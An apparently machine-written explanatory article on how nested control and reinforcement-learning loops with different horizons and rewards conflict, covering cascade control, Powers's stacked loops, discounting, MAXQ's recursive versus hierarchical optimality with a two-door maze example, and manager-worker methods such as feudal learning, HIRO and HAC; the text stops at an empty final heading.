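# Conflicting objectives across time horizons in hierarchical learning agents

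## Nested control loops, time horizons and objectives

A hierarchical learning agent is a program, machine or animal whose behaviour comes from several nested control or learning loops. Each loop measures a result, scores it against some standard and changes something in response. The loops usually run at different speeds and count consequences over different lengths of time. A delivery robot may correct its steering many times a second while another part of its program picks a destination every few minutes. Two loops can therefore give the same action opposite scores. A detour, a test or an hour of practice scores badly over the next few seconds but may score well over a day. The objective of the whole agent is also harder to name because each loop has its own standard.

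### Cascaded controllers

The simplest nested loops run in industrial plants. Control Engineering's *Fundamentals of cascade control* describes a water tank heated by steam. A single controller adjusts the steam valve based on the water temperature, so if pressure falls in the supply line, it doesn't react until the water has cooled. Cascade control adds a second controller that measures the steam flow. The slow outer controller compares the water temperature with the desired temperature and sets a target, or setpoint, for the steam flow. The fast inner controller adjusts the valve until the flow matches the setpoint. A fall in pressure reduces the flow almost at once, so the inner controller corrects it before the water has cooled much.

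All this depends on the inner controller being quick. Control Engineering puts the minimum at three or four times the speed of the outer one. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 10, and its example is a voltage converter with a current controller nested inside the voltage controller. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, derives the lower limit in two ways. Both use the time constant, the time in which a simple system closes about 63% of the gap to its target. After two time constants it has closed 86.5% of the gap, after three 95% and after four 98.2%, so an inner loop with four time constants between one setpoint change and the next has for practical purposes arrived. The other derivation looks for oscillation. Let τ₁ be the time constant of the outer loop and τ₂ that of the inner. The motion of the combined system depends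 on the solutions of

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0,

and these are real numbers, which means no oscillation, only if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4. Skogestad recommends a ratio between 4 and 10. At 3 or less the two loops start to interfere with each other, and performance suffers. Such interference needs no difference of purpose, because both controllers may serve the same tank of hot water. The outer one is simply correcting an inner one that has not finished.

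In a larger plant, the layers have different objectives by design. An optimisation layer at the top minimises the cost of raw material and energy less the price of the product. The supervisory layer below it holds chosen quantities at the setpoints that the optimisation produces. A regulatory layer at the bottom keeps flows, levels and pressures from drifting, and its objective does not include money. Skogestad counts the freedom to use different objectives and models in each layer among the main reasons for splitting up a control system. The choice of quantity that links two layers is therefore important. For example, a marathon runner who wants the shortest time should not fix a speed in advance, because the runner does not know the best attainable speed, and heart rate may be a better setpoint.

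### Powers's stacked loops

William Powers applied the same scheme to people and animals. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) described the nervous system as a stack of feedback loops in which the output of a higher loop is a goal for the loop below. Powers reasoned that two feedback systems driving the same output go into violent conflict. A higher loop therefore has to act on the lower loop's reference signal, the value that the lower loop works to match, instead of adding its own push to the muscles.

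A 1973 essay in Powers's collection *Living Control Systems* (1989) gives the clearest example of nested control loops. A soldier stands at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram ought to raise the arm by about 30 degrees, but the arm moves by only one degree, so some loop is holding its position. The soldier then receives an order to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The position loop does not oppose this slow movement because a higher loop, which controls pointing, moves the arm by changing the position loop's reference. Whether a displacement of the arm counts as an error therefore depends on the reference that the pointing loop has set.

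Higher loops in this theory are slower and deal with more abstract quantities. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a later robotics paper, places tendon tension and muscle length at the bottom, in the spine, and arm configurations higher up. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on a form of group therapy that draws on Powers, extends the hierarchy to ordinary life with an example in which the goal of being successful sets the goal of meeting deadlines, which sets the goal of staying late to work on a project. A person may therefore stay late because of a goal two levels up, even if the evening itself has little appeal.

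Engineers call controllers that run at the same time outer and inner loops. In machine learning, those terms often refer to nested learning processes, so "higher level" and "lower level" are less ambiguous terms for the controllers. In a hierarchy like Powers's, the lower level's only standard is the reference it currently receives from the level above, so there is little room for their objectives to conflict. Conflict becomes a serious problem once the lower level has its own rewards.

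### States, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out as follows. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow,

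R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a learner trained in this way is called myopic. At γ = 1 delay costs nothing, which is workable only for tasks that come to an end, since otherwise the sum may grow without limit.

The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. By the Bellman equation, this value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent with a good value function can therefore look only one step ahead when choosing an action and still take the distant future into account, because the value of the next state already includes the rewards expected after it. A loop's horizon is the stretch of time over which consequences affect its score, and this can be much longer than the stretch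 it explicitly simulates.

### The price of a delay

Suppose that an action costs c now and brings a gain G after k steps, and that doing nothing brings neither. The action is worth taking if

γᵏG > c.

Take a cost of 1 and a gain of 2 that arrives ten steps later. Without discounting the action is an obvious bargain. With discounting the answer depends on γ:

| Discount factor γ | Present value of the gain | Gain less cost |
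|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.933 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.81 | +0.81 |

The decision changes where γ equals the tenth root of c/G, which is about 0.933. The difference between discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 compounds with each step of delay. At 0.9, the agent should accept a loss of 1 now for a gain of 2 later only if the wait is six steps or fewer. At 0.99, it should accept a wait of up to 68 steps. Both agents have exact values for the loss, the gain and the delay, and each decides correctly under its own discount factor.

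A fixed cut-off excludes later rewards entirely, while a discount factor only reduces their weight. A loop that adds up rewards over only the next five steps counts the loss but not the later gain, however large G is.

### Options and subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives an agent units of behaviour that last longer than one step. The most widely used is the option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced as an extension of the usual notion of an action. An option consists of a rule for the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for grasping might start when an object is within a robot's reach and stop when the gripper holds it. A higher-level policy chooses among options, and hundreds of primitive actions may pass between two of its decisions.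 Choosing among options is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies.

Longer units do not by themselves make an agent more patient. In the standard formulation, the discount still applies to each underlying step, so a reward at the end of a ten-step option is still weighted by roughly γ¹⁰ and the calculation above does not change. If the designer instead applies γ once per higher-level decision, the ten-step option is discounted only once, and the gain of 2 is worth 1.8 even at γ = 0.9. A higher level can therefore have a longer horizon than the level below it even when both use the same γ.

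The designer also has to specify what a lower level should do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Thomas Dietterich, whose MAXQ framework dates from 1998, distinguishes three approaches. The programmer can write each subtask's full policy, as in the simplest use of options, write a partial program that leaves some choices open for learning, or supply only an ending condition and a local reward and let the agent learn the rest. MAXQ takes the last approach. Its local reward for ending a subtask in a given state is a pseudo-reward, which comes from the designer rather than the environment. Dietterich points out that the programmer must guess how desirable each possible end state is. If the guess is bad, every subtask's policy can be the best for its own reward (recursive optimality) while the overall policy earns less than the best the hierarchy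 allows (hierarchical optimality).

Committing to subtasks can make a hierarchical agent take more steps even when all its levels share a single reward. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the effect for a small grid world with a penalty of 1 per step. A higher level that learns to pick subtasks and let each one run to its end needs 12 steps on average, or 11 if it is then allowed to choose again at every step. One that learns while choosing at every step needs only 8, but 14 if it must then let each subtask run to its end. The reward is the same in all four cases, so the differences come from when the higher level may choose, during learning and afterwards. A hierarchical agent can therefore perform badly without any conflict of objectives.

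### Running levels and learning loops

The pointing loop and the position loop of Powers's soldier run at the same time in the same body. There is a different kind of nesting between an agent and the process that shapes it. Powers meant his stack of control loops as a model of behaviour after learning, and he proposed a separate reorganising system, present from birth, that builds and alters the stack. This system monitors bodily quantities, such as those behind hunger, whose proper levels are inherited. When these quantities drift from those levels, the system changes connections in the nervous system more or less at random. The larger the error, the faster it makes these changes. An arrangement that reduces the error slows the changes and so tends to survive.

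A higher level can intervene while the lower level is acting, by moving the target or stopping a subtask halfway. An outer learning loop affects behaviour by changing the agent, often only after the consequences are known. For example, an engineer might train twenty myopic learners, run each for a year and keep the one with the best yearly total. The one-year horizon then influences which agent is kept, but no part of that agent needs to compute anything about next month. A running higher level applies the longer horizon inside the agent, each time it chooses a subtask.

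Many systems have both kinds of nesting. Robots with a higher-level policy and a set of options usually learn both, often at different rates and sometimes from different rewards, so a two-level agent may also have two learning processes.

### Where the conflicts come from

The most direct source of conflict is a difference in horizon. Two levels with the same rewards and the same knowledge will disagree about the ten-step bargain if γ is 0.9 in one and 0.99 in the other. Such differences are normal in layered agents. The section on *Hierarchical Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines lower layers partly by their much shorter planning horizons, and adds that people react within fractions of a second at the lowest level while planning decades ahead at the highest. For example, a student may take a particular course for the sake of a career.

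Levels can also have different rewards. If the lower level's reward excludes the gain of 2, no increase in γ will make that level accept the cost. A pseudo-reward can have the same effect as a higher γ. A lower level with γ = 0.9 falls short by 0.30, so an immediate bonus of 0.31 is enough to change its choice, while a myopic learner needs a bonus of more than 1. To distinguish such cases, Liu and Jing label every value with the task whose reward is being counted and the level that currently has the decision. One possible remedy is to let the higher level choose again at every step. In their analysis, this never lowers the return of an optimal higher level in a two-level hierarchy, but it can in deeper hierarchies, where the tasks in between may have rewards of their own.

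Levels also differ in the information they have, usually by design. In feudal reinforcement learning, "managers" set subgoals for "workers" and reward them for reaching these. The managers use a simplified state that omits the details the workers handle. The textbook's delivery robot has a top layer that holds a list of named places and a middle layer that steers towards coordinates and turns left when a whisker touches an obstacle. The middle layer reports only whether the robot has arrived. If it has not arrived after 200 steps, the top layer moves on to the next place on the list, with no record of what stood in the way. Differences in information can cause a conflict even when the levels share the same horizon and reward. If both levels use γ = 0.99, but one estimates the chance of receiving the gain at 90% and the other at 50%, the expected gain is worth 1.63 to the first and 0.90 to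 the second. Only the first value exceeds the loss of 1. Better communication could resolve this conflict, but not one caused by a difference in γ.

### Three meanings of "the agent optimises X"

An agent's objective can mean the training objective, which a learning process uses to change the agent; the behavioural objective, the reward function that best explains what the agent does; or a represented objective, a goal encoded inside the agent that it uses to choose actions. Powers's theory has a rough counterpart for each. Pushing on the soldier's arm tests for a behavioural objective, because if a disturbance has far less effect than physics predicts, some loop is controlling the disturbed quantity. The reference signal corresponds to a represented objective, though Powers conceded that the test does not specify the signal's source. The bodily errors that drive reorganisation correspond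 to a training objective. A person might have learned to point because pointing once brought food, but the loop that now aims the arm at a helicopter would contain no reference to food.

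## A robot leaving a room by one of two doors

Two levels of one agent can conflict even in a maze small enough to solve by counting steps. Dietterich describes two rooms side by side, with an upper and a lower door between them. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and must reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of -1, with no discounting. The top-level task, Root, has two subtasks. Exit ends when the robot has left the left room by either door, and GotoGoal ends at the goal. The programmer sets Exit's pseudo-reward to 0 at both doors, so both are equally good places to finish under Exit's score.

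The upper door is better for the whole journey, because the robot has 2 moves left from there and 6 from the lower door. The exit value of a state is the return still to come when a subtask ends there, so the exit values are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower.

### Counting the steps

Suppose the robot starts 3 steps from the lower door and 5 from the upper. Exit's score is −3 for the lower door and −5 for the upper, so its policy leads to the lower door, and the whole journey takes 9 steps. Going through the upper door would take 7. The two extra steps to reach the upper door save four steps afterwards, but they only lower Exit's score, which stops counting at the door.

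Let d_U and d_L be the distances to the upper and lower doors. The upper door gives the shorter journey if

d_U + 2 < d_L + 6, that is, if d_U − d_L < 4.

Taking up to 4 extra steps is therefore worthwhile, although at exactly 4 the two routes are equally good. Exit's policy takes no extra steps. In the table, the lower door is always 3 steps away, and the distance to the upper door varies.

| Steps to upper door | Return by upper door | Return by lower door | Exit's choice | Best for the whole journey |
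|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −9 | upper | upper |
| 5 | −7 | −9 | lower | upper |
| 7 | −9 | −9 | lower | either |
| 9 | −11 | −9 | lower | lower |

The two levels disagree only when the upper door is farther away, but by fewer than 4 steps. An observer who saw the robot start only from places where the levels agree could not tell whether it was minimising the distance to a door or to the goal.

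The two levels conflict because they stop counting steps at different points, not because of discounting, since γ is 1 at both levels. Root's value for the illustrative start is −9, which is correct, so the top level doesn't lack information. But Root can only call Exit in the left room, and Exit's policy determines which door the robot uses. The robot therefore follows the lower level's objective, which the programmer chose.

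Setting the pseudo-rewards to the exit values removes the conflict. The upper door then scores −5 − 2 = −7 and the lower door −3 − 6 = −9, so Exit's policy leads to the upper door. The same comparison gives the best door from every other start. Only the gap between the two pseudo-rewards matters here, so 0 and −4 would work as well. With a gap of g, Exit's policy accepts up to g extra steps to reach the upper door, so a gap that is too small or too large can send the robot through the wrong door. If the programmer sets the gap at 10, a robot that starts 1 step from the lower door and 9 from the upper will walk to the upper one and need 11 moves instead of 7. To set the gap correctly, the programmer has to know how long the journey takes beyond each door, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

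### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A MAXQ subtask i has an ending condition, a pseudo-reward function R̃ᵢ, and a set of permitted actions, which may include other subtasks. A hierarchical policy π contains one policy πᵢ for each subtask, and Root is subtask 0. V^π(0, s) is the expected return of the whole task when the agent follows π from state s.

A policy π is hierarchically optimal if, in every state s, its return V^π(0, s) is at least as high as that of any other policy the hierarchy allows.

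A policy π is recursively optimal if each πᵢ maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N + γᴺR̃ᵢ(s_N)],

given the policies of the subtasks below it. Here the r's are the environment's rewards while subtask i runs, N is the number of steps it takes and s_N is the state in which it ends. Rewards after s_N appear only to the extent that the programmer has put them into R̃ᵢ.

When both pseudo-rewards are 0, the policy that leaves by the nearest door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. A hierarchically optimal policy has to include moves that are suboptimal for the Exit subtask alone.

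The loss can be much larger than two steps. In *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2007) tested an automated vehicle that carries parts between two rooms, again with two doors. Delivering a part from the first machine gives a reward of 20, delivering one from the second gives 1, and every other action gives −1. A subtask called Go to Machine chooses which machine to visit, but its score only counts rewards up to arrival, so it leaves out the reward for delivery. Without pseudo-rewards, Dietterich's learning algorithm and two others that aimed at recursive optimality learned to alternate between the machines. Two algorithms that aimed at hierarchical optimality learned to serve the first machine every time, but they learned more slowly because they had more parameters.

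### How MAXQ divides up a value

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and has to go to one of the four. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The top-level task, Root, calls two subtasks, Get and Put. Each calls Navigate to reach a marked square, then performs a single pickup or putdown action.

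MAXQ splits the value of each choice at the point where the chosen action ends. Let V(a, s) be the expected return while action or subtask a runs from state s. Let the completion function C(i, s, a) be the expected return from the end of a to the end of its parent task i. The value of choosing a within task i is then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) splits again in the same way, until only a primitive action and its immediate reward remain.

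Suppose that the taxi is one square south of a passenger at the red square who is going to the blue one. The value of this state has four parts:

- Moving north costs 1, so the first term is −1.
- That move completes Navigate, which adds 0.
- Get still needs the pickup, which adds −1.
- Root still needs seven moves and a putdown and then receives 20, which adds 12.

The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. Counting directly gives the same result, since the trip takes ten actions and earns 20.

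For the robot that starts 3 steps from the lower door, the same sum is −1 for the first move, −2 for the rest of Exit and −6 for the rest of Root. The −6 is part of Root's completion function, but Exit's policy depends only on the first two terms and the pseudo-reward. The program can therefore accurately record the total reward for leaving by the lower door and still send the robot through it.

Dietterich's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The one used to choose actions inside the subtask includes the pseudo-reward, while the one the parent uses to evaluate the subtask includes only actual rewards. With a single function, a pseudo-reward penalty of 100 for a bad ending would enter Root's values as if it were part of the actual reward.

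### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges, with probability 1, to a single recursively optimal policy for the given hierarchy and pseudo-rewards. The proof requires that the task either discount future rewards or give every deterministic policy some chance of finishing. The learned values must stay bounded, and the learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also keep trying every action in the states it keeps visiting, while its choices become greedy in the limit.

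The theorem also requires the agent to break ties between actions of equal value by always choosing the one that comes first in some fixed order. Without this rule, there may be several recursively optimal policies with different returns. In the maze, a robot 4 steps from each door gets the same Exit score either way, but the whole journey takes 6 steps through the upper door and 10 through the lower. The fixed order determines which door the robot uses, and the theorem holds for any order the programmer chooses.

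The theorem is useful because it means all the subtasks can learn at once, and the lower ones don't have to finish first. But it does not bound the gap between the policy MAXQ-Q learns and the best one the hierarchy allows. With zero pseudo-rewards, longer training in the maze only makes it more certain that a robot at the example starting position will take the lower door.

### Why accept the weaker standard

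Recursive optimality is attractive because a subtask can be solved without regard to its context. If the goal moves from the top of the right room to the bottom, the lower door may become the better one, which would make an Exit policy trained with the old exit values wrong. An Exit policy trained with zero pseudo-rewards still reaches a door as well as it did before. It may not be the best policy for either goal, but the program can reuse it for both, and it depends only on the robot's position.

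A method that guarantees hierarchical optimality generally can't learn a subtask without regard to what comes after it. Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, which are partial programs with some choices left open, let later rewards affect choices inside a subtask. If those rewards depend on where the goal is, the subtask must take the goal's location into account.

State abstraction means leaving out irrelevant parts of the state. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is. The paper sets out five conditions under which MAXQ can leave out such details and still converge to its recursively optimal policy.

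State abstraction reduces the number of values MAXQ stores in the taxi task from 14,000 to 632. The task has 500 states, which combine 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger positions (one of them inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. Flat Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, stores one value for each of 6 actions in each state, or 3,000 values. MAXQ without state abstraction needs more because every subtask has its own tables. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000 values but needs only 400, because its values depend only on the taxi's position (25 options), the target (4) and the action (4). The rewards for the four moves take up another 2,000 values and shrink to 4, since every move has a reward of −1. The values for the reward still to come after Get fall from 500 to 16, because the taxi always finishes Get at the passenger's square and its starting point no longer matters.

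The saving from 500 to 16 holds only without discounting. If γ is below 1, the present value of the later delivery depends on how long Get takes, which depends on where the taxi started. Discounting therefore makes it unsafe to ignore the starting position, even though the taxi ends up in the same place.

### What this bought in the experiments

Dietterich compared MAXQ-Q with flat Q-learning on three tasks. The first was a harder taxi task in which each move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise, and the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after pickup. The second was Leslie Kaelbling's maze, a 10-by-10 grid with random starts and goals and subtasks for reaching 12 landmarks. The third was Ron Parr's maze, which had long corridors full of obstacles.

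| Task | Speed of MAXQ-Q compared with flat Q-learning | Values stored by MAXQ | Values stored by flat Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | about 2 times as fast | 632 (standard version) | 3,000 (standard version) |
| Kaelbling's maze | about 3 times as fast | 6,171 | 40,000 |
| Parr's maze | about 10 times as fast | 52,043 | fewer than 16,704 |

In the taxi task, MAXQ-Q took about 40,000 steps to match the best policy the hierarchy allows. This result depended on state abstraction. Without it, MAXQ-Q learned more slowly than flat Q-learning on both of the first two tasks. In Parr's maze, state abstraction could leave out almost nothing, so the gain in speed required a much larger table, while Parr's own method stored only 4,300 values. Dietterich did not know whether MAXQ-Q had reached a recursively optimal policy in that maze, and he judged a hand-written policy that used the context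 to be better than any recursively optimal one.

Flat Q-learning learned more slowly than an agent that followed the hierarchy strictly, but it performed better in the end. A taxi that has to complete Navigate before Root can choose again is slow to respond when the passenger changes destination. Dietterich therefore let the agent choose again at every level after each primitive action. This brought the taxi up to optimal performance. In Kaelbling's maze it saved about one action per trip, but flat Q-learning still found routes about one action shorter. Choosing more often would not help the robot with two doors, because Root can call only Exit in the left room.

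### A robot that never arrives

A bad ending condition can do more damage than a bad pseudo-reward. Suppose that the robot can also move west, and that the programmer defines the subtask for the right room by analogy with Exit, so that it succeeds when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A robot that has just come through the upper door is two moves from the goal but only one from the room it left, so the subtask's best policy is to step back. Root then calls Exit, which brings the robot through the door again, and the cycle repeats forever. The number of moves grows without limit even though both subtasks succeed every time.

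The fix is to count only the goal as success. In practice, Dietterich gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100, which worked well on the problems tested. These pseudo-rewards would not help the robot choose between the two doors, though, because both are successful endings for Exit.

Parr's maze had the same problem. A subtask for leaving a corridor had to end at a different intersection from where it began. Without that condition, the agent would have learned to take one step backwards, because the starting intersection was the easiest to reach.

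Rewards can also end up at the wrong level. Dietterich adds a fuel tank to the taxi, with a penalty of 20 for running dry before the delivery. Root decides when to refuel, so Navigate should be able to ignore the fuel gauge. But the penalty arrives while the taxi is moving, and a Navigate subtask that ignores fuel cannot predict it. In Dietterich's solution, the programmer divides the reward, assigning the penalty for each move to the bottom of the hierarchy and the fuel penalty to Root. The levels then have different objectives by design, because the fuel penalty counts towards Root's score but not Navigate's.

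### Revising the exit values

If the programmer cannot guess the exit values, the program can calculate them. *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (Dean and Lin, 1995) divides a large planning problem into local ones, solves these separately and combines the solutions. Its iterative method starts with guesses for the exit values and finds the best local policies for them. It then replaces the guesses with values from the combined solution and repeats.

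In the two-room maze, this takes one revision. With a guess of 0 for each door, the robot at the illustrative start leaves by the lower door. The combined solution gives the doors values of −2 and −6, which make the robot leave by the upper door. The next round changes nothing because the robot cannot move west to return to the left room, so the values beyond the doors do not depend on Exit. In a building with many connected rooms, a new policy in one room changes the exit values of its neighbours, so revisions may have to pass back and forth many times.

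Dean and Lin proved that their method converges to an optimal policy. But the program has to solve all the subtasks again in each round, which, as Dietterich points out, may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. The resulting policies also fit one particular goal, which removes much of the benefit of reuse.

Dietterich proposed a version that works during learning. Whenever subtask j ends in state s′, the program moves the pseudo-reward for s′ towards the value that the parent i assigns to that state:

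R̃ⱼ(s′) ← maxₐ Q̃ᵢ(s′, a),

where Q̃ᵢ is the parent's action value, including its own pseudo-reward. If the subtask ignores part of the state, the pseudo-reward becomes an average over the details left out. Dietterich expected this to converge to the best policy possible with the given abstractions but did not prove it. Learning would take longer than with fixed pseudo-rewards. That may be worthwhile for a task the agent faces many times, since a usable policy would be available early and would improve later.

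### Preparing for every exit value

Another approach is to prepare several policies for each room before knowing what its exits are worth. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013) describes such a method, which dates from 1998. It builds a cache of policies for each room so that any set of exit values has at least one nearly optimal policy in the cache. The agent then solves a small high-level problem to choose which policy to use on entering each room. If the reward moves to a different room, the caches for the unchanged rooms still work.

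The simplest way to build a cache is to lay a grid over all possible combinations of exit values and solve the room once for each grid point. If values range from V_min to V_max, the grid spacing is ε and the room has d exit states, this takes

((V_max − V_min)/ε)ᵈ

policies. With a range of 10 and a spacing of 0.5, a room with two exits needs 400 policies and a room with four needs 160,000. Parr's improvement is to search for the exit values at which the current cache does worst, add a policy for that case, and repeat until the worst error is small enough. The search uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The cache can still grow exponentially in bad cases, and Dietterich considers the method quite inefficient because it has to solve so many linear programs.

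The accuracy guarantee also gets weaker as the horizon grows. If the local error in every region is at most ε, the combined policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore needs more accurate local policies to get the same overall guarantee.

In a modest version of the idea, the programmer writes a few copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards, and the parent learns which one to call. Two copies of Exit would be enough for the maze, one with a pseudo-reward that is always higher for the upper door and one with a pseudo-reward that is the same for both doors. Root could call the first whenever the upper door is worth the walk. This gives Root the choice of door, but the programmer has to foresee that the choice will matter.

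### Passing exit values down

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, have the parent supply the exit values at the moment it calls a subtask. They start from a value with three parts,

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e,

where Q_r is the return while the chosen action runs, Q_c is the return from then until the subtask ends, and Q_e is everything after that. For the robot at the illustrative start, a first step towards the upper door has the value −1 − 4 − 2 = −7 and one towards the lower door −1 − 2 − 6 = −9. MAXQ keeps the first two parts and puts the programmer's pseudo-reward in place of the third. Learning Q_e directly would remove the guesswork, but Q_e covers all later rewards and so may depend on almost every variable in the task.

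Marthi and colleagues avoid learning Q_e as a separate table. The parent already has values for the states in which its subtask can end. The subtask learns only P_e(s′ | s, a), the probability of ending in state s′ after choosing a in state s, and then calculates

Q_e(s, a) = Σ P_e(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value that the parent passes down. The parent's values include those it received from its own parent, so rewards far in the future can affect a choice several levels below.

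Much of the exit value is the same whatever the subtask does, so it does not affect the choice. If a taxi driver owns shares, their value at the end of a trip does not depend on the route, so Navigate can leave it out. A subtask needs exit values only for things that are relevant to the parent task and that the subtask can change. If a subtask can end in only one state, as Navigate does in the simplest taxi task, Q_e can be left out and the recursively optimal choice is also hierarchically optimal.

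The test used a 6-by-6 grid with two waiting passengers and 15,552 states. The recursively optimal learner did slightly worse than the others because it too readily served generous passengers bound for remote places. Its score for a trip included the fare but not the disadvantage of ending up far from the next passenger. The new method reached a better policy. It also learned slightly faster than a method that learned Q_e directly, which somewhat surprised the authors.

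The method has drawbacks. The program has to learn the probabilities of the different endings, and the designer has to specify which variables a subtask cannot affect. Sometimes no exact shortcut exists. In one example, the taxi pays a toll when traffic is heavy, and the road ahead divides into a slow, safe route and a fast one past cliffs. Traffic never slows the taxi down, but the best turn at the fork depends on how heavy the traffic is by then. The probable length of the trip therefore depends on the traffic now, so Navigate can no longer ignore it.

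## Simulated robots with a manager and a worker

In Dietterich's maze, the programmer decided in advance how good each ending of a subtask was, but a program can learn this instead. A higher-level policy, the manager, issues a new subgoal every few steps, and a lower-level policy, the worker, learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives. Researchers have tested this scheme mostly on simulated robots, especially a four-legged one called the ant.

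Ant Push is one of the tasks that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) used in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* to test HIRO, a manager-worker method. The environment rewards the ant for approaching a target behind a movable block. Walking straight ahead earns the most reward for the first few steps, but it pushes the block to where it closes off the path. To reach the target, the ant has to accept less reward at first, walk left around the block and push it to the right.

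### The two objectives

The manager in HIRO observes the state every c steps, typically ten, and outputs a subgoal g, which is a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. Its own reward comes from the environment. If R_t is the environment's reward at step t and j counts the manager's decisions, the manager's objective is

J_manager = E[Σⱼ γʲ (R_jc + R_jc+1 + … + R_jc+c−1)].

The worker's reward at each step is minus the distance that remains to the subgoal,

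r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_t+1‖,

and its objective while one subgoal lasts is

J_worker = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᶜ⁻¹r_c−1].

The worker's objective includes none of the R's. The manager also has the longer horizon, since it applies γ once per decision, or every c steps. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the manager gives a reward 500 steps away a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.007 for a learner that discounts every step.

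In Ant Push, the worker does not have to consider long-term reward. Once the manager places a subgoal to the left of the block, walking left gives the worker the highest immediate reward. The subgoal has the same effect as a well-chosen pseudo-reward, except that the manager learns it from the environment's rewards. The detour scores poorly only on the environment's short-term reward, and the agent follows the manager's objective as long as the worker can reach the subgoals.

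### From feudal learning to HIRO

The manager-worker scheme dates from the early 1990s. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton divided a maze of 32 by 32 squares into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current area. Under a principle they called reward hiding, managers reward only obedience. A worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and gets nothing if it misses the subgoal but happens to achieve the manager's own goal. This lets the lower levels become competent before the top level has ever succeeded. Under a second principle, information hiding, a manager sees only a simplified state, and a worker doesn't know the orders its manager has received.

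The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. It then learned much faster, since a manager could send the agent straight to another part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system could reuse its skills, though it first had to learn to stop searching the old place. Because the maze was divided into quarters, the final policy still included some bad moves, such as going north where south was better.

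HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) brought the idea to neural networks and continuous movement. They appeared independently in 2017 and 2018, and later papers use both as baselines. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) built HAC with up to three levels. Each level has a fixed number of attempts to reach its goal and receives a penalty of 1 for each attempt until it succeeds. HIRO has two levels. After ten million steps of training, its best policies succeeded in 99% of trials in a U-shaped maze, 92% in Ant Push, and 66% in Ant Fall, where the ant has to push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

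### Costs on the way to a subgoal

The worker's score doesn't include penalties from the environment on the way to the subgoal. In Ant Gather, another of HIRO's tests, the ant gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb. In a simplified version, a robot moves one unit per step in four directions, and its subgoal is 4 units straight ahead with a bomb halfway. If the robot walks through the bomb, its distances from the subgoal after each step are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the worker's undiscounted return is −6. The best route around the bomb takes two more steps and gives a return of −10.8. The worker therefore walks through the bomb, and the manager loses 1.

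The manager can learn from this loss, but it can only avoid it by choosing subgoals with safe direct routes. Moving the subgoal one unit to the side is not enough in this example, because the worker still gets −7.8 for going through the bomb and −9.2 for going around it. The worker's objective determines the route between two subgoals, as it does under recursive optimality in the maze.

In HAC, even the manager's reward ignores such penalties. It depends only on the state the worker reached and the manager's own goal, so every route to the same place earns the same reward. Levy and colleagues chose this reward deliberately, because they train each level as if the levels below it were already optimal, and without a model of the environment nobody knows which route an optimal worker would take. If the ant had to avoid bombs under this reward, no level would be penalized for hitting them.

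### Subgoals out of reach

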